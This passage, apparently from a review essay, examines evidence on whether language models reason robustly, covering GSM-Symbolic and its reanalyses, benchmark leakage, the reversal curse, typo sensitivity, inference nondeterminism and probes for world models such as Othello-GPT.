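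*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) is a more recent test of the same kind. It compares ordinary programs with versions that swap the meanings of familiar symbols or replace them with new ones. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model, scored 78% on human-written programs with new symbols when it reasoned step by step, so the new symbols alone did not defeat it. Its accuracy fell to 23% on programs that also had new symbols but came from a fuzzer, a tool that generates programs automatically. All the models that coped reasonably with human-written programs did worse on the fuzzer's, by 13 to 40 points on average. The fuzzer's programs may be unfamiliar, more complicated, or both, and the scores don't show which.

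### Changing the numbers

School mathematics seems to offer a cleaner test, because changing the numbers in a problem need not make it harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions with the same solution steps as the originals. In further versions, they added clauses that lengthen the solution, or a single irrelevant clause. They tested 25 models, most of them small. The table shows five, including o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

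| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two further clauses (%) | One irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. Changing only the names and numbers in the problems produced little evidence of this in the strongest models. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point, and o1-mini's rose. Adding two clauses to the problems lowered the small models' scores sharply, but o1-preview did about as well as on the original problems.

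Even the drops in the small models may be partly due to chance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) treat each question as a trial that the model passes with probability $p$. The number of correct answers out of $N$ then has variance $Np(1-p)$. A model with an 80% chance on every question has a standard deviation of four points on a set of 100, so its score could easily differ by several points from one set to another. Under this model of chance, 21 of the 25 language models showed no significant difference between the original and new questions, while three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better.

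Two of those four exceptions look like clerical errors. The published scores and standard deviations of Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b on the new questions are identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions, although each model scored quite differently from its tuned version on the original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver that has understood a question should get every version of it right, so any variation is a sign of trouble. That standard makes no allowance for slips in arithmetic, which people make too. Still, a drop that is not statistically significant may be real. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from separate families together, they found weak evidence that models did worse on the new questions.

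The new questions also have larger numbers. In the paper's example template, the original question has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% with the larger ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop in the model's actual score, but the estimate comes from one template. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% of its calculations were right on the original set and 98.3% on the new one. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, while the model's score fell by eight.

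Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The performance of eight models changed significantly, but for four of them the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. They also had the models write short Python programs to do the arithmetic. This removed the effect in Phi-2, which suggests that the model had set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The original claim therefore seems to hold for a few small models but not for language models in general, even those of 2024.

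Accuracy varied much more on a puzzle about Alice and her siblings. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has $M$ sisters, the answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister. They tried four pairs of small numbers and ran each 60 times. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The pattern was the same with three different sets of instructions.

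Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain this. When the researchers described the same kind of family and asked how many girls there were in total, the answer was again $M + 1$ and the models did well. The versions also differ in whether they mention the brothers or the sisters first, so sensitivity to wording may have contributed.

However, the results are poor evidence of pure memorisation, because when the larger models answered correctly, they usually also gave correct reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is fragile, not that they cannot reason. Asking many times and taking the most common answer does not help, because the most common answer is wrong on the versions that models do badly on. The first reasoning models had not solved the problem either, as the performance of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also fluctuated strongly across versions of the puzzle.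 It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 have solved it, and this is now hard to test with the same puzzle because its text and answer have been public for over two years.

### Adding a clause that does not matter

Irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy the most in GSM-Symbolic, and Ivanova and colleagues found this drop significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total, even though small kiwis still count. In another, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year, which led o1-preview to subtract 10% from today's prices.

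People usually mention things for a reason, so a solver might sensibly treat an irrelevant clause as a hint. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945, the models lost about as much accuracy as in the original study. But many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost between zero and two points of accuracy, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

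GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the test used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published, so progress since 2024 can't explain why its losses disappeared. But GPT-5.5, which filtered the clauses, is itself a language model and may have removed exactly the ones that mislead language models. Claude Opus filtered more leniently and kept about 36% of the clauses, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero, so the result depends less on one judge.

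Ambiguity also does not excuse every mistake in the original study. Liam's question is about what he should pay now, so last year's prices are irrelevant. GPT-4o's 32-point drop probably reflects both real errors and defensible readings. Apple's questions, or people's answers to them, would help show the proportion of each.

### Memorised, or only harder?

A simple model makes the difficulty explicit. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the original questions and solves each of the others with probability $s$. Suppose also that a variant is harder, so that the chance of solving it is only $d$ times as high. Then

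$$a_{\text{original}} = r + (1-r)s, \qquad a_{\text{variant}} = ds$$

where $a$ is accuracy. There are two measurements and three unknowns, so a drop alone can't reveal how much the model recalled. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the original GSM8K questions and 82.1% on the new ones. If the two sets are equally hard ($d = 1$), it recalled about 33% of the original answers. If the arithmetic estimate for the toy problem holds for all the templates ($d = 0.95$), it recalled about 10%. To estimate recall, an investigator has to find out separately how much harder the variants are, for example from models that show no sign of having memorised the originals.

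In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions in which the model predicts what a function returns for a given input. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions and left the code unchanged. With the new inputs, GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. In separate tests, they kept the original input and changed the code without changing what it does, either by rewriting parts of it or by giving the variables random names. They also tried a prompt that told models to track types and report errors.

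| Model | Original (%) | New inputs (%) | Rewritten code (%) | Renamed variables (%) | Original inputs, new prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

The new inputs were not much harder in general. Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did as well on them as on the originals, and the open models, whose scores could have fallen further, lost only about one point on average. With $d = 1$, the formula implies that GPT-5.2 recalled the answers to about 96% of the original questions.

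The last column supports the same conclusion. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap almost disappeared because the score on the original inputs fell. GPT-5.2 reached 99% only when the program, input and prompt were all as published. Training leakage (overlap between the training data and the test) would produce this pattern. Some of the fall has another cause. In about 4% of the cases the model had previously got right, the new prompt led it to predict errors that did not occur.

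Spiess and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and they find it surprising that GPT-5 Nano beat a newer flagship model. They suggest that Nano's weights may be stored at lower precision, which can make a network less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation would be that the models did different amounts of reasoning. The researchers used each provider's default settings, which may call for different numbers of reasoning steps, and the prompt told models not to output anything extra. If GPT-5.2 answered with little or no reasoning, then about 76% to 80% is what it can score that way, and the rest came from recall. Running it again with more reasoning would show whether this explanation is right.

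Spiess and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56% of programs, and Gemini 3 Pro for 97%. They present the lower figure as a sign of weak understanding, but it would have been only about 10% if GPT-5.2's mistakes had fallen at random. The model seems to have followed some programs reliably and others poorly.

Another apparent failure was mostly due to the prompt. When an input made a program crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time with the original prompt, which asked for an output without mentioning errors. After the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49% to 98%.

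People would be another useful comparison, because few of them have memorised a benchmark, but most of what these studies say about people is conjecture. Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse on counterfactual tasks under time pressure, but could do well with enough time. They acknowledge that some of the tasks are harder for anyone. For example, a musician asked to name a note of a tune in an unusual key will often recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the results of a schoolchild who understood a problem would not vary as much as the models' do when only the names change, and Nezhurina and colleagues describe the Alice puzzle as easy for people. Both claims are plausible, but they are not measurements of how people perform.

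### Knowledge that does not carry over

A model that learns a fact in one direction can fail to use it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities and trained models further on sentences about them. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description did. When the researchers gave a model the second half of a sentence it had learned and looked for the first half, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

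Because the people are fictional, the reversed sentence can't have appeared elsewhere in the training data, and answering the reversed question takes no extra calculation. The failure concerns facts stored in the model's weights. When the sentence is in the prompt, a model can generally use it in either direction.

The cause lies at least partly in how developers train models. A standard model learns to predict what comes next, so a sentence that begins with the name teaches it only to get from the name to the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which is trained this way, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Further training with a different method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu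 and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models also did much better on reversed questions.

The reversal curse can be reduced, but these studies all predate the models of 2025 and 2026. A fair test of a current model would repeat the original experiment with newly invented people. Questions about famous people would not show whether the curse is gone, because the training data probably contain the popular facts in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues point out that most facts are rare, so even training data covering the whole internet would contain many of them in only one direction.

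*Potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, is a related failure in which a model explains a concept correctly but can't apply it. For example, it might explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then write one in which they don't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that this failure is pervasive and undermines many benchmarks. Exams for people rely on *keystone questions*, which a person can answer only by understanding the concept. If a model can answer them without that understanding, a high score is weaker evidence of it.

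The potemkin rate is the share of application questions that a model gets wrong among the concepts it has defined correctly:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = P(\text{wrong application} \mid \text{correct definition})$$

Suppose a model correctly defines 90 of 100 concepts and then gets one question about applying each of those 90. If it fails 27 of the questions, its failure rate is 30%. The ten concepts it could not define do not count. This rate should be compared with chance, because a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would have a failure rate of 50%.

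A high rate shows that a model's definitions are a poor guide to what it can do. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because applying a concept often takes other skills. A model that has the concept of a haiku may still miscount syllables, since its input is tokens, not sounds. Students also recite definitions they can't use, so how much models differ from people here depends on how often people who pass the keystone questions fail the application questions.

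## Why small input changes alter the output

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, so a slip that a reader barely notices can change that input a good deal. The program that splits text into tokens may have a single token for "reason", but it has to build "reaspn" from fragments that rarely occur together. In most models a word's token includes the space before it, so an extra space can have a similar effect. These changes in the tokens follow from how the software works, but it is harder to show that the fragments cause wrong answers, and many of the changes that alter answers involve no typo.

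### Damaged words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one word in ten in the questions of four benchmarks, either by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without changing its words. On the GSM8K word problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard slips and 56.9% with swaps. Three other open models of similar size showed much the same pattern, so the extra length does not explain the lower scores.

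Their attempt to isolate the effect of fragmentation is less convincing. They padded clean prompts with neutral words to match the token counts of the damaged ones, and ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 problems. The model scored 66.2% with the padding, 64.2% with keyboard slips and 68.2% with swaps. A difference of two points could be chance, and the model did better with swaps than with padding. In the main experiment, swaps had lowered the same model's score by 28 points, so this control did not reproduce the effect it was meant to explain.

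Among 4,160 cases that models got right with clean text, the odds of a wrong answer after the text was damaged nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in fragmentation. In another test, researchers replaced the internal representations of about three damaged tokens per problem with those of clean tokens. Llama's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. This is direct evidence that the damaged tokens contribute to errors, although the repair also restores part of the correct text.

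Fragmentation alone does not explain the drop in accuracy, however. Errors typical of scanned documents broke up words more than swaps did, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 91% on GSM8K with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce fragments that appeared in the model's training data. That is plausible, but they tested only 100 problems and did not check that data.

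When a swap changed a numeral, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it changed only other words. But swapping the digits of 24 gives 42, which changes the problem and its answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody could recover the original quantity from the altered text. Some of the loss on GSM8K is therefore not due to sensitivity, since the model may have correctly solved the altered problem.

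### Common tasks and likely answers

Because language models learn mainly by predicting Internet text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected them to do better on tasks that appear often in such text. They also expected models to do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

The best-known example in "Embers of Autoregression" compares two similar calculations. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, when the correct answer is 490.2. GPT-4 was unreliable even on the conversion formula, with 33% of its answers correct over the whole test, and it never got the other calculation right.

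Simple ciphers are better evidence, because it's easier to rule out difficulty as the explanation. GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 82% right for a shift of one and 76% for a shift of three, but only 2% for a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in writing about ciphers (Julius Caesar used three), but a shift of two is rare. GPT-4 also scored 80% when sorting in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse alphabetical order. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

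Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not.

These are correlations, and McCoy and colleagues counted frequencies in public collections of web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. But they derived the predictions from the training objective, and it's hard to think of another reason why a shift of two should be so much harder than a shift of one or three. Extending this explanation from rare tasks to rare wordings is more speculative. Rewording may well replace a common form of a request with a rare one, but nobody has shown that this explains why changing a bracket or line break affects the output.

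The same team then tested the reasoning model o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1-preview almost always succeeded in forming a word from the second letters of other words, while GPT-4 had succeeded 3% of the time. But the gap returned when the tasks were harder, and on some rare tasks the model needed far more reasoning tokens to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy also still depended heavily on the likelihood of the answer, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Training for reasoning had weakened these effects but had not removed them.

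### A lean towards one answer

A model can also favour one answer whatever the question is. Early work on this used prompts with worked examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) described three such biases, summarised in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Models favoured the label that was most frequent among the examples, the label of the last examples in the prompt, and words that are common in general. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts* (Lu et al., 2022) studied the order of the examples, which often matters more than their number, according to *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang et al., 2026). The recency bias is one obvious reason, since a new order can put a different label last.

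Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures this bias and corrects for it. The tester replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each label. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive and a real review a 60% chance. Dividing each of the review's label probabilities by the corresponding value for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for positive and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for negative. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the review has a 39% chance of being positive, and its classification changes to negative.

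A related method estimates a model's preference for particular option letters by rearranging the options in a few questions. Both methods need the model's probabilities, which not every provider reveals, and the tester has to measure the preference again for each new prompt. They also assume that the preference is roughly the same for every question.

### Answers close to a tie

Whatever pushes a model towards one answer, the push matters most when the model was nearly undecided. This is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the alternative:

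$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If "yes" has a 55% probability, its log-odds are 0.20. A new prompt layout that lowers the log-odds by 0.4 brings them to −0.20, or 45%, so at a temperature of zero the answer changes to "no". If "yes" starts at 95%, the same change lowers its log-odds from 2.94 to 2.54, or 93%, and the answer stays the same.

A small shift in log-odds can therefore change many answers with little effect on accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model's log-odds for "yes" are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Lowering them all by 0.4 flips about 79 answers from yes to no, those whose log-odds were between 0 and 0.4. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, "yes" was correct for about 55% of these questions. Roughly 43 answers then go from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by less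 than one percentage point.

Sadrieh found that, across four open models, particular combinations of wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples, and that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. Each wording may help with some questions and hurt with others for reasons of its own, but a wording that shifted the model's preference between answers by the same amount on every question would also produce some of this pattern, because it would change only the answers that were nearly tied.

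The number of real questions close to a tie depends on the model and the test. Xie and colleagues scored answers to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, and found that scores varied much less between versions for instructions with higher average scores, a pattern they call a scaling law. This fits the threshold account, since a model that does well on a task is probably also more confident in its answers. But an average close to the maximum of 100 leaves little room for variation anyway. Some versions also made the instruction vaguer or added irrelevant background, so they did not all make the same request.

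### Long answers, and runs of the same prompt

A small change to the prompt is more likely to alter a long answer than a short one. Suppose the change has a one in a thousand chance of altering any given token. A ten-token answer then has a 1% chance of containing at least one altered token, while a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. Many of these alterations are harmless, such as a synonym, but the model predicts each token from the text before it, so some alterations change the rest of the argument.

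Rounding errors show this well because they disturb the calculation without changing the prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a commentary on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in the 16-bit arithmetic that many models use. Adding 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 from left to right gives 1276, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1277.

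Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and *batch size*, the number of requests a computer handles together. The models always chose the most probable token, so there was no random sampling. Two runs produced identical text until a point where "have" was more probable than "know" in one run, by 46.65% to 46.64%, and less probable in the other. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the 12 combinations, or a little under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was only one point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

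The two reasoning models varied more than the two ordinary ones. Their answers are much longer, so errors can build up over more tokens. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely next tokens were often nearly tied. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that identical prompts can get different answers mainly because the number of requests processed together in a batch keeps changing, which changes how the software splits up its sums. The batch includes other users' requests, so someone who sends a prompt to a commercial model can't control its size. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but most of the operations give exactly the same result when repeated. The company ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different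 answers. After it rewrote the operations to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In one test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation due to sampling, but not the variation due to batching and rounding. Neither kind is caused by changes in wording. Repeating an unchanged prompt, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their judges, measures both together.

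### Tracing a flipped answer through the network

Two studies from 2026 look for the point inside the network where equivalent prompts part ways. A network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare these lists for two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of the correct answer obeys

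$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two lists and $g$ measures how strongly the answer responds to changes in them. A network that recognises pictures tends to bring pictures of the same kind closer together as they pass through its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70.

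A large upper limit allows a large change in the answer but does not cause one. The numbers in the lists also tend to be larger in later layers, so some of the growth may have nothing to do with meaning. When Liu and Chu forced the two lists to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. They present this as proof of a causal role, but it is not very surprising that making two inputs the same inside the network makes the outputs more alike. More usefully, they found that the template around a question typically affected the scores of the next token more than the question did, in models with at most 4 billion weights.

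In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied cases where a model solved an arithmetic problem correctly but failed on a slightly reworded version. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by changing the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". To find where the errors arose, they used *activation patching*, which copies the network's internal values at one layer from the successful run into the failed run. If this restores the correct answer, the values it replaced carried the error.

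| Model | Flips (% of pairs) | Flips after a name change (%) | Flips after a number-format change (%) | Answers restored by patching | Best repair (% of flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 27.3 | 63.1 | 3 of 60 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 23.5 | 43.8 | 43 of 60 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 0 of 60 | 7.2 |

Llama's failures seem to pass through a few identifiable places in the model, while those of the other two models are spread out. In all three, the provisional predictions for the two versions of the input separated about two layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it did not. The researchers propose three types of failure on this basis, but each type is represented by only one model, so the differences may only reflect the quirks of those models. Even in Llama, knowing where the failures occur did little to help fix them, since the best repair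 fixed about one flip in eight.

The flip rates look too high. By the paper's definition of a flip, Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the originals in the number-format half, but Zhu and colleagues measured 39.7% on GSM8K for the next version of the same model. The counts may include changed answers that were wrong to begin with, or the program that read the answers may have mishandled the new formats. Either error would also weaken the patching results, because some of the 60 failures per model would not be real.

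Neither study explains why a particular wording leads to a particular error. A model that relies on many narrow rules (a "bag of heuristics") might apply different rules to different wordings, but these experiments don't test that.

### What reduces the sensitivity

The most direct remedy is to train models on many wordings, or templates, of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) did this in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, training four models of up to 8 billion weights on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Their main score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. For the smallest Llama model, training on varied templates raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. The larger Llama gained little, and some methods lowered its score on the worst template. With every method, a gap of 40–57%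 remained between the best and worst templates.

Two more elaborate methods, which reward a model for treating equivalent prompts alike, mostly did no better than mixing the templates. They made the model more consistent on the training tasks, but not on new ones. One difficulty is that, for more than half of the weights, at least two templates pushed the same weight in opposite directions. Sadrieh's thesis describes a method for reducing these conflicts before each update. In models where training adjusted all the weights, it nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. It is unknown whether any of these results hold for models hundreds of times larger.

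A user who can't retrain a model can average its answers over several wordings. The question in the earlier example had log-odds of 0.20. If each wording shifts them at random with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single wording gives the less favoured answer 31% of the time. Averaging over 16 wordings reduces this to about 2% if the shifts are independent. Averaging makes the answer more stable, but it can't remove an error that all the wordings share.

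More specific instructions can also help. Xie and colleagues used a program to add technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, for example by replacing "fix the code" with a request to debug it against syntax standards. This reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. They used one model to write the answers and another to grade them. Making a prompt more specific also slightly changes the request, though this hardly matters to a user who knows what they want.

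Correcting typos automatically can lower a model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair damaged questions before answering them, its accuracy on a reading test fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages that the questions were about.

Written-out reasoning helps only in some cases. It helped o1-preview with rare tasks, but it hardly reduced the effect of typos in *Brittlebench*. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and found that keyboard typos lowered its accuracy more in thinking mode than with reasoning switched off.

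| Benchmark | Reasoning off, clean (%) | Reasoning off, keyboard slips (%) | Thinking, clean (%) | Thinking, keyboard slips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 88 | 77 | 89 | 70 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 95 | 79 | 91 | 83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 83 | 77 | 86 | 63 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 97 | 93 | 96 | 87 |

The average loss was 14.7 points with thinking and 9.3 without, though on PIQA the loss was larger without thinking. If the slips changed about a fifth of the answers, the 5.4-point gap between the averages has a standard error of around three points, so it could still be due to chance. Swapping characters also lowered scores more with thinking (8.7 points against 5.0), which makes chance a little less likely.

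Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. This is a guess, because they could not see the model's internal values, and it does not fit the table very well. The largest extra loss was on HellaSwag, where the model picks a plausible continuation and has little to calculate. Golsefid's results are also evidence against it, since the reasoning model o4-mini barely lost accuracy on noisy mathematics problems. However, the two tests used different noise and different models. A fair comparison would test both models on the same damaged questions, with the numerals left intact.

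## Looking for world models inside the network

Two models that both score 99% on a test may have learned very different things. Suppose one has a sound general method but makes occasional random slips. It should also score about 99% on unfamiliar problems, and taking the most common of several answers would remove most of the slips. Suppose the other relies on a thousand narrow rules, ten of which are wrong. It would score 99% on a test that used every rule equally often, but it would fail nearly every problem that needed one of those ten, even with repeated attempts. The test score doesn't distinguish these cases, so some researchers look inside the network for a *world model*, an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules that connect them, which the network uses to produce its output.

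### What counts as a world model

People who argue about world models often mean different things by the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that an experiment can check. They start by requiring a simple function $g$ that reads the state of the world from the network's internal values:

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

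Here $w$ is the world, $\alpha(w)$ is the network's input about it, $f_1$ is the part of the network that turns the input into internal values, and $\varphi(w)$ is the state of interest. In practice $g$ is a *probe*, a small trained classifier, and researchers accept a close match instead of exact equality. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the state by itself.

Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

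- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the state directly from the input. Otherwise the network may only be passing on what it received.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read the state from the output. A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative has to represent that distinction, so finding it inside is no surprise.
- It is *causal* if changing the represented state changes some aspect of the output to match. In a 2017 network that continued product reviews, for example, fixing the value of one neuron made the new text positive or negative.

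A world model may also be *local*, meaning it works for only some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in a general-purpose system.

The definition deliberately covers states but not the rules by which one state leads to another, so a network could satisfy it without being able to simulate the effect of an action. But perfect performance is not enough to satisfy it. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table, and the three researchers see no use in saying it has a model of the game. Others judge world models by behaviour instead.

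### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so the colour of a square can depend on moves from much earlier in the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any description of the board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without the games that began with one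 of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the internal values, was right for at most 80% of squares, not much better than the 73% it achieved on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reached 98%. This left open the possibility, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises, that the probe rather than Othello-GPT had computed the board.

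*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. Its linear probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. This probably worked because a disc's colour depends on the product of two values. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$ and white when it is −1. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, but no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can, so a linear probe for colour fails even if both values are easy to read.

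Some facts about the board, such as which squares have discs, are also easy to work out from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with predictions that assume no disc ever changes colour, so only information about the changes counts in the network's favour. By this standard too, the evidence for a world model is strongest for "mine" and "yours".

### Changing the board inside the network

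Researchers can use a probe to read the board from the network's internal values, but the network might never use that information. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the internal values until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. If the later layers use the board, the network should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

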